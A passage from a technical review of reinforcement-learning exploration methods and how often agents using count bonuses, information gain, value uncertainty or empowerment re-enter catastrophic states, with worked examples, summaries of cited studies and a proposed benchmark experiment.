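The theoretical weakness of a 1/n bonus may hardly matter in an easy task. *EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) compares several methods on Chain, a task with five states, where a method whose bonus shrinks like 1/n scored 3,430 on average and MBIE-EB, which uses a 1/√n bonus, scored 3,462. On DeepSea, a harder exploration task, the 1/n method converged more slowly.

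Ma and Lee's own method, EUBRL, changes how the agent uses its reward estimate. Instead of adding a bonus to the estimated reward r̂, it uses

(1 − P)r̂ + P𝓔,

where 𝓔 is the epistemic uncertainty and P is that uncertainty divided by its maximum. While the agent is uncertain, it gives little weight to reward estimates that may be wrong. This makes sense for ordinary rewards, but it also weakens early evidence of a catastrophe. Take C = 9 and 𝓔 = 10/√(n + 1), so that P = 1/√(n + 1). After one entry, the penalty counts at only 29 per cent of its size. The door looks worth −2.6 + 5 = 2.4, and the agent goes back. Had the designer added the same 𝓔 to the full penalty, the door would look worth −1.9 and the agent would stay away. At C = 99 the agent stays away under both rules. Ma and Lee did not test such cases: their guarantees assume rewards that are never negative, and the deliberate penalties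 in their tasks are small costs for moving.

### Randomness mistaken for ignorance

Information gain and surprisal differ sharply when a hazard has random results. If a door leads to one of two rooms with equal probability, the agent can learn this, and the table shows the information gain fading almost as fast as for a door with a fixed result. The surprisal stays at 0.693 however much data the agent collects, because it still can't predict which room comes next.

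Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent keeps watching a television that shows random channels. Burda and colleagues put such a television in a maze of nine rooms, where an agent had to find a goal and could use one of its actions to switch to a random channel. The television drastically slowed learning, although some agents learned to reach the goal consistently after long training. The same lasting error arises without true randomness when the model is too simple to capture the dynamics or the agent cannot see all of the state.

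If the model also predicts rewards, a larger penalty can make a dangerous door more attractive. The earlier door pays 2 with probability 0.98 and −99 otherwise, so even a perfect model's squared error in predicting its reward averages 0.98 × 0.02 × 101² ≈ 200. If the agent adds 0.01 times that error to its reward, the door looks worth about −0.02 + 2 = 1.98, and the agent prefers it to the known door indefinitely. If the rare penalty rises to 999, the average reward falls to −18, but the bonus rises to 196.

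Caron and colleagues compared the signals in Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They added noise to the car's movements, and in one version the noise was greater at high speed and near the bottom of the valley. As the model learned, ensemble disagreement fell towards zero, while prediction error and the entropy of the predictions levelled off at higher values. A planner that used disagreement as its bonus solved the version with uneven noise in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 8 of 20 when the same planner used entropy.

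A Bayesian method can still make this mistake. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent scores actions by both reward and information. The information term measures how much the agent expects an observation to reveal about the hidden state. Kandemir and Çelikok show that when the agent can identify the state exactly, this term becomes the entropy of the predicted next state, which stays above zero if transitions are random. Even with the true model, their agent can keep losing reward because it is drawn to random transitions.

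Correct information gain can also keep an agent near a random hazard for a long time, because there is more to learn. If K results all occur fairly regularly, the gain after a large number of visits, n, is about (K − 1)/2n. A door that sends the agent to any of 21 places at random therefore takes about 20 times as many openings to reach the same low gain as a door with two random results. In continuous environments the decline may be slower still. Caron and colleagues derive a rate of n^(−1/(2 + d/α)) for one kind of model, where d is the number of input dimensions and α describes how smooth the dynamics are. With d = 2 and α = 1, 10,000 observations reduce the rate only tenfold.

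These results concern models whose uncertainty is calculated properly or approximated well. *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents an approximation for deep reinforcement learning that needs less computation, because the agent computes its bonus from a closed-form formula instead of training another network. The accuracy of such approximations matters near a hazard, since any randomness counted as model uncertainty gives the agent a lasting reason to return.

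### Avoiding death because it is boring

An agent trained without external reward may still learn to stay alive. Burda and colleagues trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. As with random network distillation, bonuses earned after death counted toward the agent's return. The agents still learned to avoid dying, because dying returned them to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, the remaining bricks form increasingly complicated patterns until the player loses the last life and the familiar, uniform wall returns.

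The strength of this protection depends on how much novelty the agent would miss while getting back. Suppose it expects a bonus of 0.5 per step where it is, and after a restart it would have to cross 50 steps of familiar ground with no bonus. With γ = 0.99, it would lose about 20 in discounted bonuses by dying, so touching a deadly object is worthwhile only if the expected bonus for doing so is larger than that. If the way back takes only two steps, the loss is about 1.

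The boredom of restarting doesn't protect the agent at the junction, because both doors lead back to the same place. This protection is also weak early in training, when the start is still unfamiliar, and late in training, when nothing new lies ahead. If every episode begins in a different level, dying may even be the quickest way to see something new. A hazard with random results can outweigh the boredom of restarting, because the bonus for it never runs out. Where each restart means repairing a robot, the agent doesn't account for the cost of the repair.

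The evidence for this avoidance is mostly indirect. Burda and colleagues report game scores, and also that rallies grew longer in a version of Pong where curious agents controlled both paddles, but they do not report how often agents died. One version of their agent outscored random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games, but in some games curious agents did worse. Breakout and Pong are also favourable cases, because staying alive in them produces increasingly varied situations.

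### Traps and planning ahead

Even if death does not reset the agent to familiar states, a trap with simple dynamics offers it little to learn, because it finds out within a few steps that nothing changes there. An agent that considers only the next step's information gain ignores how little it can learn afterward and may enter the trap. *Learning controllable dynamics through informative exploration* (2025) calls such a choice myopic and recommends taking future gains into account.

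Loxley (2025), in *An Optimal Policy for Learning Controllable Dynamics by Exploration*, works out what a far-sighted explorer does. In the smallest example, the agent has 20 steps and two actions. In the starting state, one action keeps it where it is and the other sends it into a trap, a state it can never leave. Under the best policy, the agent stays in the starting state for six steps, enters the trap on the seventh, and spends the remaining steps learning how both actions work there. Planning for information therefore delays the entry but does not prevent it, because the trap is also part of the environment the agent is trying to learn. If the trap produces random results, an agent that plans to maximise surprisal has reason to enter early and deliberately.

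The delay also depends on knowing about the trap beforehand. Loxley tells the agent that one action in one state leads to a trap, and finds out which by simulating policies from the start state and comparing how much they learn. Those simulations amount to resets, and an agent that acts only once in the real environment has no failed runs to compare.

A guarantee of eventual good performance does not ensure that an agent avoids traps. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that explores with a probability that depends on how much information it expects to gain, and this probability falls to zero as it learns. They prove that the agent's value approaches the best value achievable from whatever situation it has reached, so an agent in a trap can also meet this standard.

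## Does tracking uncertainty about value avoid danger better?

A value-uncertainty method tracks how unsure the agent is of the total reward an action will bring, whereas visit counts and the information gain from a model don't depend on how good or bad the action turns out to be. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017) point out in *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* that an agent with only a single value estimate for each action can't tell an action it has never tried from one it has tried many times and found to be poor. An agent that also records its uncertainty has a reason to try the first and avoid the second.

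Suppose the bad door at the junction always gives a penalty of 99 and then shows the agent one of 21 pictures at random before the reset. An agent that follows information gain has a reason to return, because it can still learn about the pictures, even though nothing it learns about them could make the door worth opening. An agent that explores only to find better actions has no reason to return once every plausible value for the bad door is below 1, the reward for the known door. This is the main argument for tracking value uncertainty, and it holds only if the agent weighs that uncertainty against its estimate of the reward. An agent that treats value uncertainty as a reward in itself also returns to the bad door.

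### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, starts from a posterior, the probability distribution that describes the agent's beliefs given its data. At each decision, the agent draws one possibility at random from the posterior, takes the action that would be best if that possibility were true, and updates the posterior with the result. The agent therefore chooses each action with the probability it currently assigns to that action being the best.

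In tasks with episodes, the agent can draw a whole environment before each episode, work out the best policy for it and follow that policy until the reset. This version is called posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL). Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that if the standard style of proof gives a regret bound for an optimistic algorithm, PSRL's regret is at most about twice that bound, on average over environments drawn from the agent's prior beliefs.

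At the junction, the update is simple if all the distributions are Gaussian. Let the agent's prior for the unknown door's value have mean μ₀ and variance λ, and let each observed reward equal the true value plus noise of variance σ². After n openings with total reward Y,

posterior mean = (Y/σ² + μ₀/λ) / (n/σ² + 1/λ),

posterior variance = 1 / (n/σ² + 1/λ).

If μ₀ = 0, λ = σ² = 1, and the agent knows that the other door pays exactly 1, then before the first entry a draw for the unknown door exceeds 1 about 16 per cent of the time. The agent therefore opens it after about six visits to the junction on average. A reward of −99 then moves the mean to −49.5 and reduces the standard deviation to 0.71. To go back, the agent would have to draw a value more than 70 standard deviations above the mean, which in practice never happens. It is still unsure of the exact size of the penalty, but no plausible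 size would change its choice.

With C = 1, the same agent enters about four times in its first 10,000 visits to the junction, so a larger penalty does protect it, but that protection depends on the assumed noise. The posterior variance depends only on how many times the agent has opened the door, so at the junction it acts much like a count bonus whose scale the designer sets through σ and λ. If a cautious designer allows for rewards that vary by 100 and sets both standard deviations to 100, the first −99 again moves the mean to −49.5 but leaves a standard deviation of 71. The agent then reopens the door on about 24 per cent of its next visits and enters about 14 times in the first 10,000. As with count bonuses, the agent starts re-entering again when the uncertainty is scaled with the penalty.

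### When counts and value uncertainty disagree

The two approaches differ more when the agent can generalise from one action to another. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) illustrates this with a linear bandit. Each option is described by a list of numbers x, and its reward is the weighted sum xᵀθ plus noise, where the weights θ are unknown. The agent's uncertainty about an option's average reward has variance xᵀΣx, where Σ is the posterior covariance of θ. Osband and colleagues found that a bonus based on how densely the options tried so far cover the space did not track the uncertainty about which option was best, and they warn that this mismatch can lead to arbitrarily poor decisions.

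Suppose a machine has two switches, and turning on either one alone gives a reward of −50. The agent has tried each switch alone 100 times, with noise of standard deviation 1, but has never turned on both together. That combination has a count of 0, so it earns the largest possible bonus. The linear model, however, predicts a reward of −100 for it, with a standard deviation of only 0.14. A Thompson-sampling agent, which tracks this uncertainty about value, therefore avoids the combination without ever having tried it.

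This works only if the effects of the switches add up. Suppose each switch gives a reward of 1 on its own, but the two together give −99. After 1,000 tries of each switch, the model predicts 2 for the combination, with a standard deviation of 0.04, and the agent turns on both. The first −99 lowers the prediction only to 1.8, because the model weighs it against 2,000 earlier observations. It takes five such results for the prediction to fall to 1, the value of a safe alternative.

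### Ensembles that disagree

Exact posteriors are out of reach for large neural networks, so Osband and colleagues approximate one with an ensemble of networks. Each member k estimates values as f_k + p_k, where f_k is a trainable network and p_k is a second network whose random weights never change. The fixed part is called a randomized prior. Training reduces the squared error

(r + γ max (f_k⁻ + p_k)(s′,a′) − (f_k + p_k)(s,a))²,

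where the maximum is over the next action a′ and f_k⁻ is an older copy of f_k. Each experience has a 50 per cent chance of entering a given member's training data, a form of resampling that statisticians call the bootstrap. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one member at random and follows that member's estimates to the end.

With enough training, the ensemble members' predictions agree in states covered by the data. In other states, the predictions differ because the members have different priors, so at least one member may assign an unvisited state a value high enough to lead the agent there. Without the priors, an ensemble trained only on rewards of zero might predict zero everywhere, and the agent would stop exploring.

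Because each member records data at random, the agent may enter a catastrophic state several times before every member has recorded the penalty. Suppose there are ten members, and each favours the unknown door until it has recorded the result of opening it. About five members record the first opening. When the agent later picks one of the others, it opens the door again, and this continues until all ten have recorded the penalty. The chance that at least one member still lacks the record after j openings is 1 − (1 − 2⁻ʲ)¹⁰. Summing this over j = 0, 1, 2, … gives an expected 4.7 openings, or a loss of about 470 at C = 99.

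The size of the penalty doesn't affect the number of entries, since a member's estimates can't reflect a penalty it has never recorded. With twenty members, the expected number of entries is about 5.7. If every member recorded every experience, one entry would be enough, but the members would then differ only in their priors and starting weights. Random priors would also lower the expected number, because some members would start with a low value for the door. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that a member learns the penalty fully from one record, which a neural network may not do.

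### Passing uncertainty back along a path

An agent that has walked down a corridor many times may still be unsure of the corridor's value because it has never seen the room at the end. Moerland and colleagues stress that the agent's certainty about an action depends on its certainty about what it will do next. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2018), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, carry uncertainty backwards in the same way that ordinary value estimates carry reward backwards:

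u(s,a) = ν(s,a) + Σ π(a′|s′) P̂(s′|s,a) u(s′,a′).

Here ν is the local uncertainty about the action's immediate reward and next state, P̂ is the agent's average belief about the transition, π is its policy, and the sum runs over next states and actions. Under assumptions that include fixed-length episodes and no return to a state within an episode, u is never smaller than the true posterior variance of the value. The agent takes the action with the highest Q̄(s,a) + ζ√u(s,a), where Q̄ is its mean estimate and ζ is a fresh draw from a standard Gaussian for each action.

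The equation adds variances, whereas a count bonus in effect adds standard deviations. O'Donoghue and colleagues show why this matters with a choice between a single reward of variance σ² and a chain of H rewards, each of variance σ²/H. After n tries of each, the agent is equally unsure of both totals. But a bonus for each step makes the chain look √H times as uncertain as it is, so the agent must take it H times as often before the bonuses are equal. In their experiment with H = 10 and a lower average reward on the chain, the agent with the count bonus took much longer to settle on the better option. If a catastrophe lay at the end of such a chain, the inflated bonus would keep leading the agent towards it.

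But the bound on local uncertainty can be very large. For a table of counts it is (σ_r² + Q_max²|S|)/n, where σ_r² is the variance of the reward noise, Q_max is the largest possible size of a value and |S| is the number of possible next states. At C = 99, with two possible next states, the bound gives a standard deviation of 140 after one entry (n = 1). This is more than the gap of 100 between the doors, so an agent that used the bound directly would often go back.

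For Atari games, O'Donoghue and colleagues estimated local uncertainty from the last layer of a neural network and scaled the random term by a tuned constant. The standard deep learning algorithm DQN scored higher with this method than with epsilon-greedy in 51 of 57 games. Game scores do not measure how often the agent died.

Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt (2023), in *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation*, avoid the need for an ensemble by treating all the weights of one network as uncertain. They approximate the posterior over the weights θ by a Gaussian centred on the best-fitting weights θ̂:

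θ ~ N(θ̂, I⁻¹/n),

where n is the amount of data and I is the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the data determine each weight. In their simplest agent, a running average of squared gradients stands in for I. The agent draws one set of weights, follows the resulting value estimates for an episode, and updates both θ̂ and the average. It matched a 20-member ensemble with randomized priors on a set of standard tasks, with a twentieth of the parameters. Schmitt and colleagues leave uses in safety to future work.

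They also warn against using the spread of the rewards in place of uncertainty about their average. If an agent compared doors by drawing a single reward for each from a perfect model, it would keep opening the door that gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.98 and −99 otherwise, because it would usually draw 2. Draws from a well-founded posterior over the average would eventually settle near −0.02, and the agent would stay away. But because the rewards have a standard deviation of 14, the agent needs about 770 openings to put the door's average two standard errors below 1, and about 15 of those openings end in catastrophe.

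### Novelty under another name

Some recent methods call their signal value uncertainty although it contains little information about value. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, introduce DEVOTE, which splits the estimate into parts. One network learns the mean value from rewards. Another learns to cancel a fixed random function on the states and actions the agent has visited, and whatever it fails to cancel serves as a measure of novelty. A third network passes this novelty back along the path, much as the uncertainty Bellman equation does. The agent then maximises

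mean value + β × (novelty here + novelty it can reach later).

In DEVOTE, the reward affects only the mean value. Near a catastrophic state, DEVOTE should therefore behave like a bonus method with long foresight, where the penalty can outweigh the bonus but doesn't reduce it. Diaz-Bone and colleagues also rescale the mean values by percentiles so that one setting, β = 1, suits every task. If catastrophes were common enough to affect those percentiles, the rescaling could shrink a very large penalty to an ordinary size, as clipping does.

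DEVOTE explored at least as widely as the other methods in three tasks without reward and earned the highest return in two robot-control tasks. A Thompson-sampling ensemble did well in one of the exploration tasks, a maze, but helped little elsewhere. None of the five tasks includes a catastrophic penalty, so they do not test whether the agent would avoid one.

### A plan that leads further into danger

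An agent that follows one draw or one ensemble member for a whole episode can carry out a long plan. Researchers call this deep exploration and often test it on Deep Sea, a grid in which a diver sinks one row per step and moves left or right. A treasure lies in the far right corner, and each move right carries a small penalty. In a grid of 30 by 30 cells, only one of about 540 million (2²⁹) action sequences reaches the treasure. Schmitt and colleagues' agent nevertheless collected it in more than 70 per cent of 10,000 episodes.

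Osband and colleagues explain that their ensemble solves a similar task because some member rates a distant, unvisited state highly enough to justify going there, even if the agent loses reward on the way. If the corner held a catastrophe instead of a treasure, an agent moving at random would almost never reach it, but the ensemble agent would head for it because it can't tell the two apart before it arrives. This supports the suspicion about coherent exploration that Amodei and colleagues raised in 2016, but only for dangers that are hard to reach by accident. Beside a cliff edge, a few random steps are enough to fall, so an agent that has learned about the edge does better following a plan than moving at random.

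Sampling new environments too often may also make an agent explore unnecessarily and behave erratically when it has nearly learned the task. Ma and Lee suggest that this explains why PSRL performed poorly on larger grids in their Deep Sea tests.

### Confidence before the first catastrophe

An agent's uncertainty about value can almost disappear before it has seen a catastrophe. Suppose a door pays 2, except that one time in 1,000 it carries a penalty of 9,999. Its average reward is then about −8. The chance of seeing no catastrophe in 1,000 openings is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. In that case, the Gaussian agent with noise of 1 would estimate the door's value at 2, with a standard deviation of 0.03. A bootstrapped ensemble would do no better, because every member's records would contain only 2s. The agent must open the door about 3,000 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a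 catastrophe, and it would suffer three on average.

The error is in the model of the rewards, which doesn't allow for a rare, enormous loss. An agent could instead know the size of the penalty and start by treating every probability of catastrophe between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After 1,000 clean openings, it would estimate the probability at 1/1,002 and the door's value at −8, so it would stay away if it chose by expected value. But it would also value a harmless door with the same record at −8, and would need about 10,000 clean openings before choosing to open that door. Because the two doors have the same record, whether the agent avoids them both depends on its prior.

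Ma and Lee's method, EUBRL, gives little weight to reward estimates while the agent is uncertain, but it is also vulnerable to a bad prior. They prove that its regret is close to the best possible for a broad class of priors. They also construct a choice between two options in which the prior is wrong but has little uncertainty, and the agent is likely to keep choosing the worse option indefinitely. For one common type of prior, they show that the uncertainty can drop too fast when rewards hardly vary. The thousand identical rewards from the door above are an example of such rewards.

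### Turning the estimate around

An agent can use the same uncertainty to be cautious. Optimistic methods add a multiple of the standard deviation to an action's estimated value, and a pessimistic method subtracts it. In the first Gaussian example, the unknown door has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An agent that subtracts one standard deviation values the door at −1 and never opens it. It therefore avoids the first entry, unlike all the optimistic and sampling methods at the junction, but it would also miss a prize behind the door.

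Too much caution can keep an agent from finding the safe route. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ORAC, a method that trains several estimators of future cost and measures how much they disagree. The sign of one coefficient determines whether the agent uses a high or a low estimate. When ORAC explores, it optimistically assumes a high reward and a low cost. It still takes rare high costs into account, because it judges the low cost estimate by the worst outcomes that chance might produce.

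McCarthy and colleagues tested ORAC in a maze with two routes to a goal. The short route usually costs 2, but costs 20 if a hidden guard is present. The long route always costs 4, and the cost limit is 5. With a 10 per cent chance of a guard, the short route's average cost is only 3.8, and an agent that considered only averages chose it in every run. A risk-averse agent without ORAC's optimism found the long route in 30 per cent of runs, compared with 80 per cent for ORAC. When the chance of a guard was 15 per cent, these rates rose to 60 and 100 per cent. McCarthy and colleagues attribute the risk-averse agent's failures to an overestimate of the long route's cost. The results describe the routes the agents settled on, and they say that ORAC does not guarantee safety while it explores.

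*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) combines optimism and pessimism by applying them in different places. Its algorithm, SOOPER, explores optimistically in simulations run on a learned model. In the real environment, it adds a penalty for model uncertainty to the predicted cost, and hands control to a fallback policy, a known way of acting that it assumes to be safe, when

cost so far + pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come > cost budget.

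At the junction, such an agent would keep using the known door as long as the pessimistic cost of opening the unknown one exceeded the budget. This protects it from a first entry as well as from re-entry, but the protection is only as good as the fallback policy and the uncertainty estimate.

Pessimism also fails if that estimate is too small. Suppose an agent has opened the door with the rare penalty of 9,999 1,000 times without incurring the penalty. Subtracting three standard deviations lowers the door's estimated value only from 2 to 1.9, so a pessimistic agent still opens it. Neural networks can also be overconfident about situations absent from their training data. When Diaz-Bone and colleagues fitted an ensemble to separate clusters of data points, its uncertainty collapsed in the gaps between the clusters, and adding a standard randomized prior did not prevent this. A different random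 function, designed to vary more with the input, kept the uncertainty high there. A pessimistic agent that relied on the plain ensemble or the standard prior could treat an untested gap between two safe regions as safe.

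## What do direct comparisons of exploration methods show?

So far, the arguments for choosing one family of methods over another have rested on calculations about one or two doors. Few experiments run several methods in the same dangerous environment, and most of those measure something other than how often the agent comes to harm.

### Lava and ice

Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, counted deaths in a grid with walls, lava and ice. Stepping into lava ends the episode, and on ice the agent may slip to a cell it did not choose. The agent starts in a corner and must first get through a gap between walls and lava. It can then reach a larger area by a shortcut across the ice or by a longer route over firm ground.

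The first agent could step forward, turn left or turn right, and it kept a table of what had followed each action in each position and direction. It always took the action with the highest predicted value of one signal, which was novelty (a visit-count bonus), information gain or empowerment. That signal was its only reward, so lava carried no penalty.

Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over what happens next:

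empowerment(s) = max I(S′; A | s).

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the action A reduces uncertainty about the next state S′. The maximum is over all probability distributions over actions. If three actions lead with certainty to three different states, empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. It is lower on ice, where the action only partly determines the result, and zero in lava, where the agent can do nothing more.

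Mantiuk and colleagues tested each signal in five runs of 10,000 steps. The agent that followed information gain discovered the most states, but it often slipped from the ice into lava. The empowerment agent never died, because it never left its starting state. An agent that followed the sum of the two signals explored most of the grid and discovered more states per death than the information-gain agent. The paper plots the numbers of states and deaths but doesn't state them in the text, so the order of the methods is clearer than the size of the gaps.

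Learning the odds of slipping on ice is risky because it takes many tries, and some of them end in lava. By Mantiuk and colleagues' formula, information gain on the ice shrinks with experience, although they say that it fails to account for randomness that more experience cannot remove. In a grid with 100 combinations of position and direction, an untried action has an expected gain of about 4.5, in natural logarithms. After ten tries split evenly between two results, the gain is about 0.005, compared with 0.0007 for an equally familiar action on firm ground. Both gains are tiny, but no penalty offsets them, so the larger one can still lead the agent back onto the ice.

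Adding the gain from untried actions to empowerment works better because the two terms matter at different times. Empowerment is at most ln 3, or about 1.1 in the same units as the gain, so the gain dominates at first and leads the agent to leave its corner. Once the gain has faded, empowerment determines the agent's choices, and the agent prefers firm ground to ice.

The number of states discovered per death is a questionable measure of safety. An agent that finds 100 states and dies ten times gets the same score as one that finds ten states and dies once, and the score is undefined for an agent that never dies. The ratio also falls over a long run, because the agent runs out of new states to find in the grid but can continue to die.

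### Learning the model from images

In a second test, Mantiuk and colleagues trained DreamerV3, an agent that learns its own model of the world from images, for a million steps. The empowerment agent now explored its corner room but still did not get through the gap, while agents with other signals did. Adding empowerment to information gain helped less than it had with the table.

The next experiments used four kinds of grid, in which the hazards were either harmful or harmless and either predictable or random. Agents first explored with only an exploration bonus, then had to earn reward in new layouts. Bonuses for novelty and information gain worked best in predictable grids, while a bonus for empowerment worked best in random ones. In predictable grids, the empowerment agents kept to a "comfort zone" far from walls and lava, or near the start. Where walls moved at random, the information-gain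 agent watched the walls and rarely reached the goal.

That last result is weaker evidence about information gain than it seems. For Dreamer, Mantiuk and colleagues measured the signal after each step as the divergence between the model's prediction before seeing the new image and its inference afterward. If the image identifies the new state with certainty, this divergence equals the surprisal, so the agent's attraction to moving walls is another case of the noisy-TV problem.

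Neither test included a value-uncertainty method.

### Rooms that are easy to enter and hard to leave

*Merits of Curiosity*, by Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, reports the opposite order for the first two signals. They generated mazes of 100 states, some with a "sink", a room of 16 states with 50 extra one-way connections leading into it. The agent can leave a sink, so it is not a trap, but leaving takes time. Over 2,000 steps in 50 such mazes, the novelty agent discovered states fastest, while agents that followed information gain or surprisal kept falling into the sink.

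The difference comes from what each agent treats as unfamiliar. The novelty agent counts visits to each state, so the sink soon becomes familiar, and the agent often takes a known route to a rarely visited state instead of testing an unknown action. The information-gain agent assesses each action separately, so each of the 50 connections is a new unknown even though they all lead to the sink. An agent that tests every action enters the sink at least 50 times. If the sink were catastrophic, at least 49 of those entries would be repeats, and information gain would not prevent them even though it fades quickly. In mazes with many branches, however, the novelty agent missed whole passages and was one of the slowest explorers.

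Gruaz and colleagues also explain why empowerment agents stay put. Their agent initially assumes that an untried action is equally likely to lead to any state. All actions in an unknown state therefore have the same predicted results, so the choice between them makes no difference and the state's estimated empowerment is zero. As a result, the agent avoids unknown states as it would avoid lava. In mazes with a sink, it mostly stayed in the sink. When the researchers gave it a correct model of the maze, it moved to the room with the most exits.

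At the junction without a reset, an empowerment agent would not open the unknown door, whether it hid a trap or a prize. With a reset and a correct model, the agent would ignore the penalty, because empowerment, like information gain, does not include reward.

A preference for control does not always protect an agent from irreversible mistakes either. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, analyse a machine with an alarm that may or may not ring one day. The agent must begin by choosing permanently between two modes. The first reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves a display switched off. The second never reveals this, but its display keeps responding to buttons, with some randomness whose odds the agent already knows. They prove that a count bonus (over any period of at least 64 steps), surprisal and empowerment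 all favour the second mode. An agent that chooses it suffers no penalty but loses the chance to learn at the start whether the alarm will ring.

Including reward in the exploration signal can keep an agent away from bad regions. *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares two related methods, CEO, which explores without using reward, and RACE, which uses it. Over ten runs, RACE visited low-reward regions much less than CEO did, and in one grid of rooms it took detours around them to reach the rooms beyond. These regions were not catastrophic, and the paper maps the visits but doesn't count first or repeated entries.

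### Six small problems

An older study tests exploration based on value uncertainty, but none of its problems contains a hazard that an agent should avoid. Zhao's 2021 master's thesis at the University of Alberta, *An Empirical Study of Model-Free Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared 13 exploration methods on six small problems, in nearly 70,000 combinations of problem and settings. The methods included count bonuses, random network distillation and the bootstrapped ensemble with randomized priors.

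No method did well on every problem. With neural networks, none averaged 75 per cent of the best achievable reward, and the ensemble did worse than an agent with no exploration mechanism. With a fixed, hand-designed division of the state space, the ensemble did slightly better than that agent. UCLS, another value-uncertainty method, found good policies on all six problems when Zhao tuned it separately for each one, but it did well on at most three with a single setting.

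Two of the problems look relevant to catastrophe. In AlpineSki, a skier on a ridge can either move along it or ski down, which ends the episode. Only the slope at the far end, about 20 steps away, gives a high reward, so skiing down early wastes the attempt. But the skier loses only that reward, worth about 1 at the start, and begins the next episode back on the ridge. The best policy also requires skiing down at the far end, even though doing so turned out badly everywhere else. In Antishaping, the reward shrinks for about 200 steps before a large reward at the end. An agent succeeds by ignoring this decline, which might be a warning near a real hazard.

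Two other problems do contain losses, but the best policy accepts them. WindyJump has a pit at one end of a corridor, with a large reward just beyond it. Landing at the near edge of the pit gives a reward of about −15, and the safe exit at the other end of the corridor gives 0.015. Gusts of wind determine how far the agent jumps. The best policy is always to head for the pit, even though the agent ends up in it about half the time, by a rough calculation from Zhao's formula. VarianceWorld has a similar gamble in which two of the five possible rewards are negative. An agent that avoided the gamble after its first bad loss would fail both tests, so a high score shows that an agent tolerates losses rather than that it can avoid catastrophe.

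Zhao's main score also leaves out most of the harm an agent might do while learning, because it counts only the reward from the last 10 per cent of 500,000 steps. Epsilon-greedy and another method based on random noise did much worse over all of training than their final scores suggest.

Zhao's episodes had no time limit, so an agent that followed a single ensemble member for a whole episode could draw one whose policy never reached an end point. The agent would then follow that member indefinitely and never benefit from a reset. Drawing a new member at every step greatly improved results in AlpineSki, Antishaping and a sparse-reward version of Mountain Car, but worsened them in VarianceWorld.

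### A game in which exploring is often fatal

In Pommerman, a game based on Bomberman, players must place bombs to clear a path and defeat opponents, but their own bombs can kill them. In *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019) calculated how often a player who places a bomb and then moves at random dies in the blast. The player has nine moves before the explosion and five choices at each, which gives 5⁹, or nearly two million, possible sequences. About 40 per cent of these end in death from a typical starting position. The share falls to 16 per cent on an empty board, which is the best case, while in a long corridor, the worst case, only one sequence is safe.

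Clearing a path to an opponent may take eight bombs. If each bomb has a 40 per cent chance of killing the player who places it, the chance of surviving all eight is 0.6⁸, or less than 2 per cent. The player receives no reward for winning until the opponents are dead, so almost all its early experience connects bombs with defeat. It may then learn to stop placing bombs, which keeps it alive but makes winning impossible. Re-entry is the opposite failure, in which the agent learns too little from a catastrophe.

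Gao and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a standard deep learning algorithm, against opponents that never moved. The agents had won no games after 5,000 rounds of 80 games each, even though they received small rewards for destroying wood and for moving to cells they had not visited recently. The researchers then added a module that used the rules of the game to remove any action that left too little time to reach safety, and the agents learned to win. They later won about 40 per cent of games against three copies of the official baseline player, where a player only as strong as the baseline would win about 25 per cent.

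The designers supplied the model that made exploration safe here. Gao and colleagues did not test whether a better exploration bonus could have done the same, and they report games won rather than deaths during training.

### The missing experiment

| Study | Methods compared | Penalty in the agent's reward | Main measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mantiuk and colleagues, agent with a table | Visit counts, information gain, empowerment | None; lava ends the episode | States discovered and deaths | Information gain discovered most but often died; adding empowerment improved the ratio |
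| Gruaz and colleagues, mazes with a sink | Visit counts, surprisal, information gain, empowerment and two others | None; the sink is slow to leave | States discovered, model accuracy, evenness of visits | Visit counts discovered states fastest |
| Zhao | Random exploration, visit counts, value uncertainty | Up to about 15, but worth risking | Reward late in training | No method did well everywhere |
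| Gao and colleagues | PPO with and without removal of unsafe actions | 1 for losing a game | Games won | Only agents with unsafe actions removed learned to win |

A limited search found no experiment that tests all three families with large penalties and counts entries into the catastrophic state. Such an experiment would need little computing power, because the junction and a few small grids would be enough to start with.

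Each environment should come in two versions that look identical until the agent enters the unknown state, which holds a catastrophe in one version and a prize in the other. If it always held a catastrophe, an agent that never explores would score best. The set should include a door with a fixed penalty, one with a rare penalty, one that shows random pictures after the penalty, and several doors that lead to the same bad room. A grid like Deep Sea, with a catastrophe in the far corner, would test whether coherent plans lead agents into dangers that random moves would miss.

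One set of runs should vary the penalty C from 1 to 999 while keeping the weight of each bonus fixed. A second set should scale the weight with C, and a third should clip the penalty. The earlier calculations predict that, with a fixed weight, a larger penalty will reduce re-entry for a square-root count bonus but not for the 2009 version of R-max or a bootstrapped ensemble.

A comparison should test every method with a reset next to the hazard, with a reset far from it, and with no reset. With resets, the runs have to be long, since a shrinking bonus can lead the agent back to the hazard after tens of thousands of safe steps. Without a reset, each run shows only whether the agent ended in the trap, so the experiment needs many runs. Even if none of 100 runs ended in the trap, the true risk could be 3 per cent.

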